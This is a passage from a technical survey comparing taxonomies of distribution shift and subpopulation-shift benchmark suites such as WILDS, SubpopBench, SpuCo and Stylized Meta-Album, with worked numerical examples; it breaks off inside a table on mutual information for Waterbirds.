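Their running example is dSprites, a set of simple drawings. The model must name the shape (ellipse, heart or square), which is coloured red, green or blue. *Spurious correlation* means much the same as in SubpopBench. For example, most ellipses in the training set might be blue and most hearts red. *Low-data drift* means that some value of an attribute is much rarer in training than in test, as when the training set has only a handful of red shapes. *Unseen data shift* means that the value never appears in training,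 as when the training set has no red shapes. Wiles and colleagues treat this as a special case of low-data drift, named separately because it matters so much in practice. They also vary the amount of label noise and the size of the training set, but count these as conditions, not shifts.

Unlike attribute generalization, unseen data shift as they define it requires the training set to contain at least two values of the attribute, so that the model has a chance to learn to ignore it. An attribute with only two values can therefore never produce an unseen data shift. The invented training set of 500 landbirds and 500 waterbirds, all on land, does not qualify because it contains only one background.

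### Why class imbalance is not among the three

Wiles and colleagues argue that their types are the building blocks of more complex shifts. With one class variable y and one other attribute a,

p(y) = Σ_a p(y|a) · p(a)

"A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift" concludes that low-data drift, unseen data shift and spurious correlation can be combined to produce any shift in the joint distribution of the label y and the attribute a. The first two change p(a) and spurious correlation changes p(y|a), and p(a) and p(y|a) together determine the joint distribution.

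The factorization is correct, but spurious correlation is only one way p(y|a) can change. With two kinds of bird and two backgrounds, three numbers can vary independently: the share of images with land backgrounds, the share of waterbirds among birds on land, and the share of waterbirds among birds on water. Low-data drift concerns the first share, and spurious correlation is a difference between the other two. If both of those fall from 50% to 10%, the background still carries no information about the bird, but waterbirds become rare. This shift is class imbalance, which needs its own type.

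Class imbalance could be called low-data drift in the class, because the notation treats the class as an attribute. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) applies the term this way to iWildCam, a collection of camera-trap photographs in which some animal species have far fewer images than others. But using the same name for rare classes and rare attributes obscures the fact that a rare class biases the ideal prediction, whereas a rare attribute by itself does not.

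The types can also produce one another. For example, a spurious correlation and a rare background can together cause class imbalance. Suppose that 90% of the birds on land are landbirds, 90% of the birds on water are waterbirds, and 90% of all training images show land. Waterbirds then make up only 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the training set.

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, use only two types, but they define each by a formula, so that one can measure how much of each a dataset contains. They set aside the features that determine the class and consider the rest. Let p(z) be the density of such a feature value z in training and q(z) its density in test. The set S contains the values that occur in only one of the two, and T contains those that occur in both. Then

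D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

*Diversity shift* (D_div) grows with the share of the data whose features are new. *Correlation shift* (D_cor) measures how far the class proportions differ at the same feature value. The square root in its formula gives little weight to values that are rare in either the training or the test data. Both measures lie between 0 and 1. The definitions assume that each class is as common in training as in test, and Ye and colleagues suggest reweighting any dataset where this is false.

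The table shows the results of applying the formulas to the invented bird datasets, where the background is the only irrelevant feature and the test set is balanced. The counts are for landbirds on land, landbirds on water, waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water.

| Training set | Four-type framework | Three-type scheme | D_div | D_cor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450/50/50/450 | Spurious correlation | Spurious correlation | 0 | 0.4 |
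| 450/50/450/50 | Attribute imbalance | Low-data drift | 0 | 0 |
| 450/450/50/50 | Class imbalance | No separate type | 0 | 0 after reweighting |
| 500/0/500/0 | Attribute generalization (unseen value) | Excluded, only one value seen | 0.25 | 0 |
| 500/0/0/500 | Spurious correlation and attribute generalization (unseen combinations) | Spurious correlation | 0 | 0.5 |

In the first row, half the images have each background in both training and test. Landbirds are 90% of the birds on land in training and 50% in test, so each class's share changes by 0.4 and the two differences add up to 0.8. They also add up to 0.8 on water. D_cor is therefore ½ × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.4. Without the reweighting step, class imbalance would also score 0.4.

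Attribute imbalance scores zero on both measures. A water background that appears in a few training images belongs to T, so it adds nothing to D_div, and if it is equally common in both classes it adds nothing to D_cor either. Removing those images raises D_div from 0 to 0.25. The two-type scheme therefore leaves out a shift that both of the others include. Missing combinations of class and background count as correlation shift, because each background still occurs in training.

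To estimate the two quantities on real data, Ye and colleagues train a network to predict, from an example and its label, whether the example comes from the training or the test set. The network has to extract features whose relationship with the label differs between the two sets. They then approximate p and q over these features with a standard density estimator, separate S from T with a threshold, and approximate the integrals by random sampling. Because of the threshold, an extremely rare feature value counts as new, which softens the jump described above.

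They checked the procedure on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. As the link between colour and class in the test set approached that in the training set, the estimated correlation shift fell from 0.67 to 0, while diversity shift stayed at 0. When the test digits were blue, a colour missing from training, diversity shift was 0.93 and correlation shift was 0.

Most of the datasets Ye and colleagues measured lie on or near one of the two axes. The definitions partly explain this, since D_div and D_cor cannot add up to more than 1. Every feature value belongs to either S or T, D_div is half the probability that p and q together place on S, and D_cor is at most half of what they place on T. But a dataset could still have 0.4 of each. The main reason is how people build benchmarks. Domain generalization benchmarks have new features in the test set by design, such as those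 of sketches. Researchers who study spurious correlations keep the same colours or backgrounds and change which classes they go with. Data not designed to have a particular shift can have both kinds, as Ye and colleagues found in variants of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The kind of shift matters for choosing a method, because no method in their benchmark beat ERM on both groups of datasets.

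A later version, OoDBench+, appeared in a journal in March 2026. In *Rethinking GA²Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) applied its division of distribution shift to tabular data. They cut connected regions out of the middle of 40 regression datasets and tested models on the removed data. They call diversity shift a generalization of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the probability of each label for a given input does not. By the 2021 formula, diversity shift is closer to a special case of covariate shift, because attribute imbalance also changes only the inputs but has zero diversity shift.

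### Shifts on several attributes

A photograph has many attributes, and each of them can shift in its own way. Jeon and colleagues take the three types of Wiles and colleagues and define a *concurrent shift* as any combination of at least two:

{S ⊆ {spurious correlation, low-data drift, unseen data shift} : |S| ≥ 2}

Combining the three types of shift gives three pairs and one triple, with each type acting on a different attribute. In the paper's version of dSprites, shape, object colour, background colour and size have three values each, so the test set has 81 equally common combinations of values. One training set combines a spurious correlation with an unseen data shift. Every square is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue, which creates the spurious correlation. Backgrounds are orange or green, so purple backgrounds are unseen until the test. Size varies freely.

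The training set then covers 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 of the 81 combinations. Of the 63 missing combinations, 27 have the purple background and 36 pair a familiar background with a new match of shape and colour. In the four-type framework, all 63 are cases of attribute generalization, and the rule that squares are red is also a spurious correlation. The term "spurious correlation" therefore covers a harder problem here than in Waterbirds, whose training set has some images of every group. Low-data drift also involves more than rarity in Jeon and colleagues' example. Red shapes are rare, but the mix of shapes among them is uneven, so red carries some information about the class.

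Jeon and colleagues combine different types of shift and leave repetitions of a single type to earlier work, so two spurious attributes at once do not count as a concurrent shift. The four-type framework can still handle two spurious attributes. Suppose that 90% of waterbird photographs have water backgrounds and 90% have a blue tint, that 90% of landbird photographs have land backgrounds and 90% have no tint, and that background and tint are independent within each class. Take a waterbird whose core features favour "waterbird" by 4 to 1. On land with no tint, the odds of "waterbird" are 4 × (1/9) × (1/9), a probability of about 5%. On land with a blue tint, the two attributes cancel out and the probability is 80%.

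An evaluation that records only the background would merge these two cases into one group. If the tint is independent of everything in the test set, half of the waterbirds on land have it. If all the birds in this group had core features like these, the ideal classifier for the training set would get about half of them right, even though its accuracy on the real worst group is zero. Defining groups by class, background and tint together would separate the two cases, but it also creates more groups, some of which will soon be empty.

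### One-to-one and many-to-many correlations

In the examples so far, each class has its own misleading attribute value. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) calls this a *one-to-one* spurious correlation and contrasts it with a *many-to-many* one, where a set of classes is correlated with a set of attribute values. Its dataset consists of generated images of four dog breeds against six backgrounds.

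In the easiest one-to-one version, most bulldogs are in a desert and most Labradors on dirt, while a small share of every breed (3% in one part of the training data and 13% in another) is on a beach. At test time, all the bulldogs are on dirt and all the Labradors in a desert. This reverses the correlation, so a classifier that classifies by background would score 0%. It would score 25% on a balanced test set with four breeds and their four backgrounds. The training data has no bulldogs on dirt, so this is also a case of attribute generalization.

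In a many-to-many version, bulldogs and dachshunds both appear in deserts and jungles in the training set, while Labradors and corgis share two other backgrounds. The test set swaps the pairs of backgrounds. A desert background narrows the choice to two breeds but doesn't distinguish between them, so the network has to learn something about dogs to fit its training data. It can still use the background to rule out the other two breeds, but this shortcut fails completely at test time.

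In one sense, a many-to-many correlation is an aggregation of one-to-one correlations, although Lynch and colleagues maintain that it is not. With equal numbers throughout, each breed has a correlation of 1/3 with each of its two backgrounds and −1/3 with each of the other two. The four-type framework can describe this without a new type, using a table with four classes and four backgrounds in which half the cells are empty.

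The two versions do differ, however, in what a model could learn. The additive formula that Mahajan and colleagues use to recover missing groups works in the one-to-one version because every breed appears on the beach. Starting with a Labrador on dirt, subtracting a Labrador on a beach and adding a bulldog on a beach gives a bulldog on dirt. In the many-to-many version, the two halves of the table share no breed or background, so this calculation is impossible. The four type names do not capture this difference, which depends on which cells of the table are empty.

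### When the same input gets a different label

All of these schemes concern how often attributes and classes occur together, but some lists of shifts are broader. *Fairness across domains* lists label shift (a change in class proportions), demographic shift (a change in subgroup proportions) and dependence shift (a change in how a sensitive attribute correlates with the label), all of which the four types can express. It also includes concept shift, in which the relationship between features and labels changes.

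In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) make this the central distinction. An *X-shift* changes which inputs occur, and a *Y|X-shift* changes the probability of a label for the same input. Of the four types of subpopulation shift, attribute imbalance is an X-shift, but spurious correlation can be either. It is a Y|X-shift if the core features leave the label uncertain, as with the bird on land that had a 31% probability of being a waterbird in the training set and 80% in the test set. If the bird is unmistakable, its label has the same probability in both sets and only the mix of images changes, which is an X-shift. Liu and colleagues therefore expect few strong Y|X-shifts in images and text, where people assign labels from the same pixels or words that the model receives.

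Tables of personal data are different because their columns leave out much of what determines the outcome. The WhyShift testbed, which Liu and colleagues built from census and traffic data, covers 169 pairs of training and test populations in which accuracy drops by more than eight percentage points. In 87.2% of the pairs, Y|X-shifts caused more than half of the loss (the paper's introduction puts the figure at 80%). An income classifier trained on data from California lost 10.3 points when tested on data from Puerto Rico, and 89% of that loss came from Y|X-shift. The relationship between the recorded features and income changed most for college-educated people working in business and education.

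They also built a subpopulation shift for comparison. Within California, they took 80% of the training data from people aged 25 or under and reversed the proportions in the test data. Accuracy fell by 11.2 points, and none of the loss came from a Y|X-shift. So changing the proportions of groups can reduce accuracy as much as testing on data from another place, but for a different reason.

Another of their results casts doubt on some popular tabular benchmarks. They trained a model on the largest demographic group of each dataset, such as white men, and tested it on the smallest, such as non-white women. Their measure was relative regret,

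E_Q[ℓ(f_P)] / min_f E_Q[ℓ(f)] − 1

where P is the training group, Q the test group, f_P the model trained on P, and ℓ the error. It compares the transferred model with the best model for the test group. On five widely used benchmarks the regret was small, which suggests that what a model learns about one group in these datasets largely holds for the other.

The four-type framework can express a Y|X-shift if the cause is a missing variable that someone could record. For example, people with identical census records might earn above the threshold 80% of the time if they work for high-paying firms and 20% of the time otherwise. If 70% of them work for such firms in one region and 20% in another, their probability of a high income is 62% in the first region and 32% in the second. Once the type of firm is a column in the table, this is an ordinary change in group proportions. If nobody knows the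 variable, one can still call Puerto Rico an unseen value of the attribute "place". That is formally correct, but it doesn't identify what has changed or what data to collect.

Y|X-shift is difficult to measure when the training and test data share few inputs, because the probability of a label given an input is undefined if that input never occurs. Liu and colleagues compare the populations only where they overlap. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) proposes a measure of Y|X-shift that is well defined and can be estimated from samples even when the populations do not fully overlap.

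### Changes inside a group

GroupDRO protects against every mixture Σ_g β_g P_g of the training groups, but it takes each P_g as fixed. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, let the groups themselves change. They minimize the worst loss over the set

{ Σ_g β_g Q_g : W∞(Q_g, P_g) ≤ ε_g for every g }

where Q_g is a changed version of group g. The distance W∞ limits how far the features of any example may move in the network's last hidden layer, while its label stays the same. The radius ε_g is proportional to 1/√n_g, so small groups get more leeway, on the grounds that a few examples give a poor picture of a group. Jo and colleagues decided against measures such as total variation distance for this purpose, because they would only allow the observed examples to change weight, and the features that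 matter might not appear in any of them.

Jo and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. The task is to recognize blond hair, and blond men are the rare group, at about 1% of the data. Of the blond men, they kept only those without glasses in the training set and only those with glasses in the test set. GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% to 59.8%, though its average accuracy barely changed (92.6% to 92.4%). The worst-group accuracy of their own method fell from 90.4% to 72.1%. Some of the decline may have another cause, since the two tests use different pictures of blond men and hair colour may be harder to judge in one set.

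A similar change to Waterbirds did much less harm. The waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in testing, yet GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 91.7%. Jo and colleagues attribute the rise to three mislabeled species in the original dataset. With the labels corrected, GroupDRO reached 94.1% on the original split, so the shift lowered its accuracy by about two points.

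Both experiments fit into the four-type framework once someone names what has changed. If glasses are a second attribute, blond men with glasses are an empty group because the training data doesn't include that combination. The seabirds are an unseen subclass, although only within one group. But the experimenters knew about the glasses because CelebA has a label for them. A new batch of photographs of blond men could differ from the old one in many ways, and most of these have no label, so the framework has no type for them and there is no group to monitor. Using a ball around the training features doesn't require anyone to name the change, but someone has to choose the ball's size.

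### Unequal accuracy without a shift

Performance can differ between groups without any distribution shift. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) study models that are trained and tested on the same population and predict the outcome as well as the inputs allow. These models still generally perform better on some groups than on others.

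Suppose a disease can be predicted with at most 95% accuracy in patients with clear symptoms and 60% in the rest, regardless of group. If 80% of the patients in one group have clear symptoms and 30% in another, the best possible model is 88% accurate on the first group and 70.5% on the second. Collecting more data from the second group or giving it more weight would not close the gap.

Pfohl and colleagues use causal graphs to distinguish reasons for such gaps. In the example, the inputs differ between groups but have the same relationship with the outcome. In other cases, an unrecorded cause makes the outcome more likely in one group, the disease is more common in one group, or the disease produces different symptoms in different groups. None of the four types of subpopulation shift covers this difference in symptoms.

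To test an explanation, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population to resemble one group in some respect, such as its symptoms, and compare the model's scores on the reweighted population and on the group. In the example, the model would also score 70.5% on a population in which 30% of people had clear symptoms, so symptoms explain the whole gap. On census data, differences in the inputs explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups when the model predicted income than when it predicted enrolment in public health insurance. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that a model that never learned to interpret unclear symptoms properly would also pass the test, because it would be equally bad at them in every group.

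Adding a fifth type to the framework would not help here, since the training and test distributions can be identical. The score would have to change instead. Under worst-group accuracy, 70.5% counts as a failure even when no model could do better, whereas relative regret compares the error on a group with the lowest error achievable on it. That lowest error is unknown, and estimating it takes a lot of data from the group, which is hard to get when the group is rare.

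## How the benchmark suites are built

A benchmark suite is a collection of datasets with a fixed procedure for training, tuning and scoring models on them. The procedure matters because a score depends on much more than the method. For ERM on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues reported 60.0% worst-group accuracy, Yang and colleagues 69.1%, and Idrissi and colleagues 85.5%. Joshi, Yang and colleagues got between 65.7% and 80.1% in a single study, *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (2023), and attributed the poor results in earlier work to a lack of data augmentation (random alterations of the training images) and early stopping (ending training when the validation score peaks). A new method that scores 86% could therefore appear to improve on ERM by anywhere from half a point to 26 points, depending on which of these figures it is compared with.

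A fair comparison must therefore hold several things equal. All methods train and test on the same examples and start from the same *backbone*, the network architecture with its pretrained weights. Each method gets the same *tuning budget*, the number of combinations of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) it may try, and the same rule selects every method's final model. Repeated runs with different random *seeds*, which set, for example, the order of the training data, show how much of a difference between methods is due to chance. Results can vary widely between runs for Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains a second model with extra copies of the examples that a first model got wrong. In experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, its worst-group accuracy on CelebA had a standard deviation of 7.7 points over five runs.

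### Shifts that arose in practice

Koh and colleagues built WILDS with experts from the relevant fields. They required each shift to come from a realistic use, to lower performance substantially, and to be possible to overcome. To meet the last requirement, every training set covers several domains and includes domain labels. Five of the ten datasets test domain generalization, four combine it with subpopulation shift, and one, CivilComments, tests subpopulation shift alone.

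The splits imitate deployment. The satellite dataset uses images from before 2013 for training, from 2013 to 2015 for validation and from 2016 onwards for testing. In CivilComments, the training and test comments come from different articles. The metric depends on the application. For product reviews, it is the accuracy at the 10th percentile of users, and for poverty maps, it is the lower of the correlations for urban and rural areas. A software package supplies the splits, the scoring code and default models with their hyperparameters, and a public leaderboard collects results.

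Koh and colleagues acknowledge that CivilComments fits the mixture definition only loosely, because a comment that mentions both women and Muslims belongs to two of its demographic groups.

Because WILDS includes only shifts that lower performance, Koh and colleagues left out five candidates that did little harm, including object recognition for self-driving cars in different locations. This is sensible for a suite meant to stimulate new methods, but it means that WILDS can't show how often shifts lower performance in practice.

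### Unseen subclasses from ImageNet

A change of hospital or camera alters many things at once. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) designed *BREEDS* to change only the kinds of object within each class. They grouped similar ImageNet classes into superclasses and used the superclass as the label, so the original labels recorded each image's subpopulation. They then randomly assigned some of the original classes in each superclass to training and the rest to testing.

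ImageNet's classes belong to WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings that groups umbrellas with roofs as "coverings" and has a "dog" branch 25 times as large as its "cat" branch. Santurkar and colleagues therefore manually regrouped the classes by appearance, moved categories of similar breadth to the same level and gave each class a single parent. They create each task by choosing a level and taking an equal number of original classes from each superclass at that level. Living-17, for example, has 17 superclasses of living things, such as apes and bears, with four original classes in each. The other three tasks have 13, 26 and 30 superclasses.

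SubpopBench includes Living-17, with image counts that match this method. It has 44,200 training and validation images, which works out to 1,300 for each of 34 original classes, and 1,700 test images, or 50 for each of the other 34.

To check that the task stays solvable, Santurkar and colleagues showed people training images from two unnamed superclasses and asked them to sort new images between the two. People's accuracy fell only slightly when the new images showed subclasses absent from the training images, and for Living-17 and one other task the drop was within the margin of error. The accuracy of standard networks fell by more than 30% in most cases. These drops are not directly comparable, because people chose between two superclasses and the networks chose among at least 13. The names were hidden to keep people from using prior knowledge, but most people would still have recognized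 familiar animals such as dogs.

BREEDS has had few successors. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) calls the setting largely under-explored and BREEDS the closest existing benchmark.

### Equal budgets for competing methods

WILDS and BREEDS mainly supply tasks, whereas Idrissi and colleagues compare seven methods on four datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. Three of the methods are ERM, JTT and GroupDRO. The other four balance either the classes or the groups, by discarding examples or by sampling the rare ones more often. Discarding can remove most of the training data. On Waterbirds, equalizing the four groups leaves 4 × 56 = 224 of the 4,795 training images, and equalizing the two classes leaves 2 × 1,113 = 2,226.

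Every method runs on each dataset with 50 random combinations of hyperparameters, five times per combination, which makes 250 runs per method and dataset and 7,000 in all. Image tasks use a pretrained ResNet-50, and text tasks use a pretrained BERT. Model selection uses worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels, even for methods that train without such labels.

Giving every method the same number of trials somewhat favors those with fewer hyperparameters. For ERM on Waterbirds, the search covers three learning rates, five strengths of weight decay and seven batch sizes, or 105 combinations, and 50 draws can cover almost half of them. JTT has two more hyperparameters, with three and six possible values, which raises the total to 1,890 combinations, and 50 draws cover at most 2.6% of them. A complicated method may therefore score low partly because the search tried so few of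 its combinations, although this handicap is arguably realistic, since users also have to spend time and compute on tuning.

SubpopBench uses less computation per method but compares many more methods on more datasets. It has 12 datasets: six of images, two of general text, one of clinical notes and three of chest X-rays. Its 20 methods include ERM, group-robust methods such as GroupDRO, methods for imbalanced classes, methods that learn features common to all domains, and Mixup, which trains on blends of examples. SubpopBench tries 16 random hyperparameter settings for each method, then reruns the best one with three seeds.

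Yang and colleagues repeat the comparison under three conditions: group labels in both training and validation data, in validation data only, and in neither. With 19 runs for every combination of method, dataset and condition, the full grid would take 13,680 runs. They report training over 10,000 models.

The small budget makes the search more vulnerable to luck, because the best of 16 single runs may have scored highest thanks to a good seed. The three reruns give a fairer estimate of how well the chosen setting works, but they can't identify a better setting that was passed over because of a bad seed. Idrissi and colleagues reduce this problem by running every setting five times.

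Yang and colleagues emphasize the condition where group labels are missing, and the benchmark also compares fewer distinct methods there than it appears to. Methods that need groups have to treat each class as a group. The main results table omits the three methods for finding common features, which leaves 17. One of these, LISA, has exactly the same results as Mixup on all 12 datasets, presumably because the two procedures are the same without group labels. The main comparison is therefore between 16 distinct procedures.

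### Real photographs in chosen proportions

SpuCo began as a software package with common implementations of methods against spurious correlations. Joshi and colleagues objected that most existing image datasets had only two classes and one easily learned spurious feature, and that Waterbirds was too small to learn from without pretrained weights. When they trained networks on Waterbirds from scratch, even balancing the groups gave a worst-group accuracy of about 50%, no better than guessing. With pretrained weights, it is hard to tell whether a method has taught a network to recognize birds or has only made better use of features learned in pretraining.

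SpuCoAnimals is a more realistic dataset of unedited ImageNet photographs in four classes. Landbirds mostly appear on land and waterbirds on water, while small dogs are mostly indoors and big dogs outdoors. Each class has 10,000 training images with its usual background and 500 with the other one. CLIP assigned the group labels by matching each photograph to captions such as "lake background". The test set has 500 images from each of the eight groups.

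The photographs are natural, but the 20-to-1 ratio is artificial. One weakness of the design is that the validation set has the same ratio and only 525 images per class, so each rare group has 25 images. An accuracy near 40% on 25 images has a standard error of about 10 points, which makes it unreliable for choosing hyperparameters. Another weakness is that no group contains birds indoors or dogs on water. An indoor background therefore still rules out birds in the test set, and a model that ignores backgrounds completely loses some valid evidence.

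A later version of the paper, *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023), compares eight methods and ERM on five image datasets, with more than 5,000 trained models. It tries 16 random settings for each method, as SubpopBench does, but reruns the best three with three seeds each, which somewhat reduces the risk of choosing a setting that did well by chance.

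The later version also adds SpuCoSun, which has four classes and 16 groups. According to the package description, *SpuCo (Spurious Correlations Datasets and Benchmarks)* from UCLA's BigML group, the classes are real background scenes and the spurious features are foreground objects made by an image generator, which reverses the roles in Waterbirds. The dataset comes in two versions, one with spurious features that networks learn early in training and one with spurious features that they learn later.

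Joshi and colleagues criticize SubpopBench for considering only three methods for spurious correlations. This is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' list, which has six methods under group robustness alone. Three of those six (GroupDRO, JTT and deep feature reweighting) are also among the eight in SpuCo, which may explain the figure of three.

### From four classes and four styles to sixteen groups

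*Stylized Meta-Album* makes its groups by style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the style of another picture. Its 12 source datasets cover subjects such as birds, aircraft and textures, with 20 classes each. The 20 styles include autumn leaves, thunder and Chinese art. Every photograph appears in every style, so each dataset has 20 × 20 = 400 groups, for a total of 4,800.

The technique, AdaIN, changes the statistics of a network's internal features. If c is a feature of the photograph with mean m_c and standard deviation s_c, and the style picture has mean m_z and standard deviation s_z for the same feature, the new value is

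c′ = s_z · (c − m_c) / s_c + m_z

A decoder then converts the changed features back into an image. This takes 0.020 seconds per image, or about 16 hours for all 2.86 million. An older technique produces better images but takes over a minute for each one, which would add up to more than five years.

Each benchmark uses K classes and K styles from one of the datasets, which gives K² groups. Each class is paired with one style. The K groups that match this pairing are *dominant* and keep all their training images. The other K(K − 1) groups are *minority* groups and keep only a fraction μ of theirs. Each class also keeps a random share of its images, between 30% and 100%, so class sizes vary.

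Take K = 4 and μ = 10%, and suppose that each class has 400 photographs. The split is 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing, and all versions of a photograph stay in the same part. Each of the 16 groups starts with 200 training images. The four dominant groups keep their 200 and the 12 minority groups keep 20 each, which makes 1,040 images. If the random shares for the four classes are 100%, 80%, 50% and 30%, the final training set looks like this:

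| Class (share kept) | Style 1 | Style 2 | Style 3 | Style 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A (100%) | 200 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 260 |
| Class B (80%) | 16 | 160 | 16 | 16 | 208 |
| Class C (50%) | 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 130 |
| Class D (30%) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 60 | 78 |
| Total | 232 | 196 | 142 | 106 | 676 |

The validation and test sets stay balanced, with 80 and 120 images per group.

This training set combines a spurious correlation with class imbalance. In style 1, class A outnumbers class D by 200 to 6, or about 33 to 1. The odds formula splits this ratio into a factor of 10 from the style and a factor of 260/78 ≈ 3.3 from the class sizes. The styles also become unequally common as an unintended side effect.

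A rule that looks only at the style would get 520 of the 676 training images right, or 77%. On the balanced test set, it would score 25% on average and zero on its worst group. For any K and μ, its training accuracy is

1 / (1 + (K − 1)μ)

With μ at 10%, this is 91% for K = 2, 77% for K = 4, 59% for K = 8 and 48% for K = 12. Increasing K therefore makes the style-only rule less useful in training, even though a dominant group is still ten times as large as each minority group in its class. To keep the rule at 77% for K = 12, μ would have to fall to about 2.7%, but in the published experiments it stays at 10% as K varies. ERM catches up with other methods at high K. The paper attributes this to greater diversity, but the style-only rule being less useful could also explain it.

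The comparison tests the seven methods of Idrissi and colleagues on eight of the 12 datasets, using an adapted version of their code. For each setting of K and μ, each method gets 15 tuning runs, guided by the results of earlier runs, and five reruns with the best hyperparameters. The reported total of 840 runs per dataset corresponds to six settings (7 × 20 × 6 = 840). K takes the values 2, 4, 8 and 12 with μ at 10%, and μ takes the values 5%, 10% and 20% with K at 2. The experiments therefore do not cover many groups combined with very small minorities. The largest training sets have 144 groups, compared with the 4,800 that the suite offers.

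Some groups are also tiny. The texture dataset has 2,400 photographs, or 120 per class. With μ at 10%, a minority group has at most six training images, or about two if its class keeps only 30% of its images. Each group has 36 test images, so an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about eight percentage points. At K = 12, worst-group accuracy is the lowest of 144 noisy scores.

Style transfer can damage the subject of a picture. To limit this, the researchers divided a classifier's accuracy on pictures in each style by its accuracy on the original photographs, and kept only styles with a ratio above 0.8. At a ratio of 0.85, the classifier still loses 15% of its original accuracy, so some low scores may come from pictures whose subjects are hard to recognize.

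### Control against realism

The table compares the six suites.

| Suite | Datasets | Methods | Tuning budget per method and dataset | Types of shift | Natural or made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WILDS | 10 | 4 baselines, plus a leaderboard | Not prescribed, defaults supplied | Domain generalization, subpopulation shift or both | Natural |
| BREEDS | 4 | Standard networks and training methods | Not prescribed | Attribute generalization (unseen subclasses) | Real photographs, made split |
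| Idrissi and colleagues | 4 | 7 | 50 random trials with 5 seeds each | Spurious correlation, attribute imbalance, class imbalance | Natural except Waterbirds |
| SubpopBench | 12 | 20 | 16 random trials, best rerun with 3 seeds | All four types | Mostly natural |
| SpuCo (later version) | 5 | 8, plus ERM | 16 random trials, best three rerun with 3 seeds each | Spurious correlation | Mixed |
| *Stylized Meta-Album* | 8 of 12 | 7 | 15 guided trials, best rerun with 5 seeds, for each K and μ | Spurious correlation with class imbalance | Made |

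The main argument for artificial shifts is that they allow causal conclusions. If a model fails at a new hospital, the staining, the scanner or the patients could be responsible. With an artificial shift, researchers can change one factor and measure the effect. Joshi and colleagues did this with SpuCoMNIST, a set of digits on coloured backgrounds in which 99.5% of each class has the same colour. They kept that proportion and changed only the size of the coloured patch. ERM's worst-group accuracy was 0% with a large patch, 66% with a medium one and 97% with a small one. The group proportions alone would not have predicted these differences. Artificial datasets can also include as many rare groups as an experiment needs, which matters when the real attribute is race or religion and the data are hard to obtain.

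The argument for using natural shifts is that methods that succeed on artificial shifts may fail on natural ones. Koh and colleagues cite work in which models that coped with artificially corrupted images were not robust to real differences between datasets, and a method that helped on a standard image dataset consistently hurt performance on satellite images. They also cite a counterexample, in which training on artificially blurred pictures helped with real blurry ones, so transfer is possible but needs testing. *Stylized Meta-Album* acknowledges that styles do not capture the complexity of attributes like gender or race, which often act through other features.

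Constructed datasets can also become less useful over time. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) leaves out Waterbirds because it is small, has labelling errors, and now yields scores too high for informative comparisons. Newer constructed datasets can postpone this problem. Lynch and colleagues, who also complained of saturated benchmarks, generated about 152,000 images for Spawrious at three difficulty levels and used a captioning model to filter out unsuitable ones.

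Control is the more important property for testing whether a method's ranking carries over from one type of shift to another. In SubpopBench, datasets with different types of shift also differ in subject, size and often the kind of input. For example, its attribute generalization datasets all contain photographs, while its attribute imbalance datasets include text and X-rays. If a method does well on one type and badly on another, any of these differences could be the reason. Style transfer could produce all four types from the same pictures, but the published comparison varies only the strength of one design. Natural data are still the better guide to whether a method will help in a particular hospital.

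The suites also overlap too much to count as independent evidence. Waterbirds and CelebA appear in the benchmark of Idrissi and colleagues, in SubpopBench and in the later version of SpuCo. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a suite for predicting how models will perform on shifted data, has 29 datasets. Only three of them cover subpopulation shift: Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert.

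## Measuring the kind and strength of shift in a dataset

Comparing methods by type of shift requires knowing which types each dataset contains and how strong they are. Yang and colleagues calculate both from the number of training examples in each group. Bell and colleagues object that these counts don't reflect how a model responds to the data, and propose a statistic computed from trained networks. The two approaches rank Waterbirds and CelebA in opposite order.

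### Measures based on group counts

For spurious correlation, Yang and colleagues start from the mutual information between the attribute A and the class Y:

I(A;Y) = Σ_{a,y} P(a,y) · log [ P(a,y) / (P(a) · P(y)) ]

It is zero if the attribute carries no information about the class. They then divide it by the average of two entropies, which gives the *normalized mutual information* (NMI):

NMI = 2 · I(A;Y) / (H(A) + H(Y)), with H(Y) = −Σ_y P(y) · log P(y)

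Entropy measures uncertainty and is highest when all values are equally common. An NMI of 1 means that the attribute and the class determine each other.

*Normalized entropy*, H(Y) / log(number of classes), measures class imbalance, and the same formula with the attribute A in place of Y measures attribute imbalance. A value of 1 means no imbalance. With two classes or two attribute values, a 90-to-10 split scores 0.47 and a 99-to-1 split scores 0.08. Attribute generalization has only a yes-or-no test of whether the test set contains a group with no training examples.

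The Waterbirds calculation uses natural logarithms. P(a)·P(y) is the share that each group would have if background and class were unrelated.

| Group | Training images | P(a,y) | P(a)·P(y) | Contribution to I(A;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.730 | 0.569 | 0.1811 |
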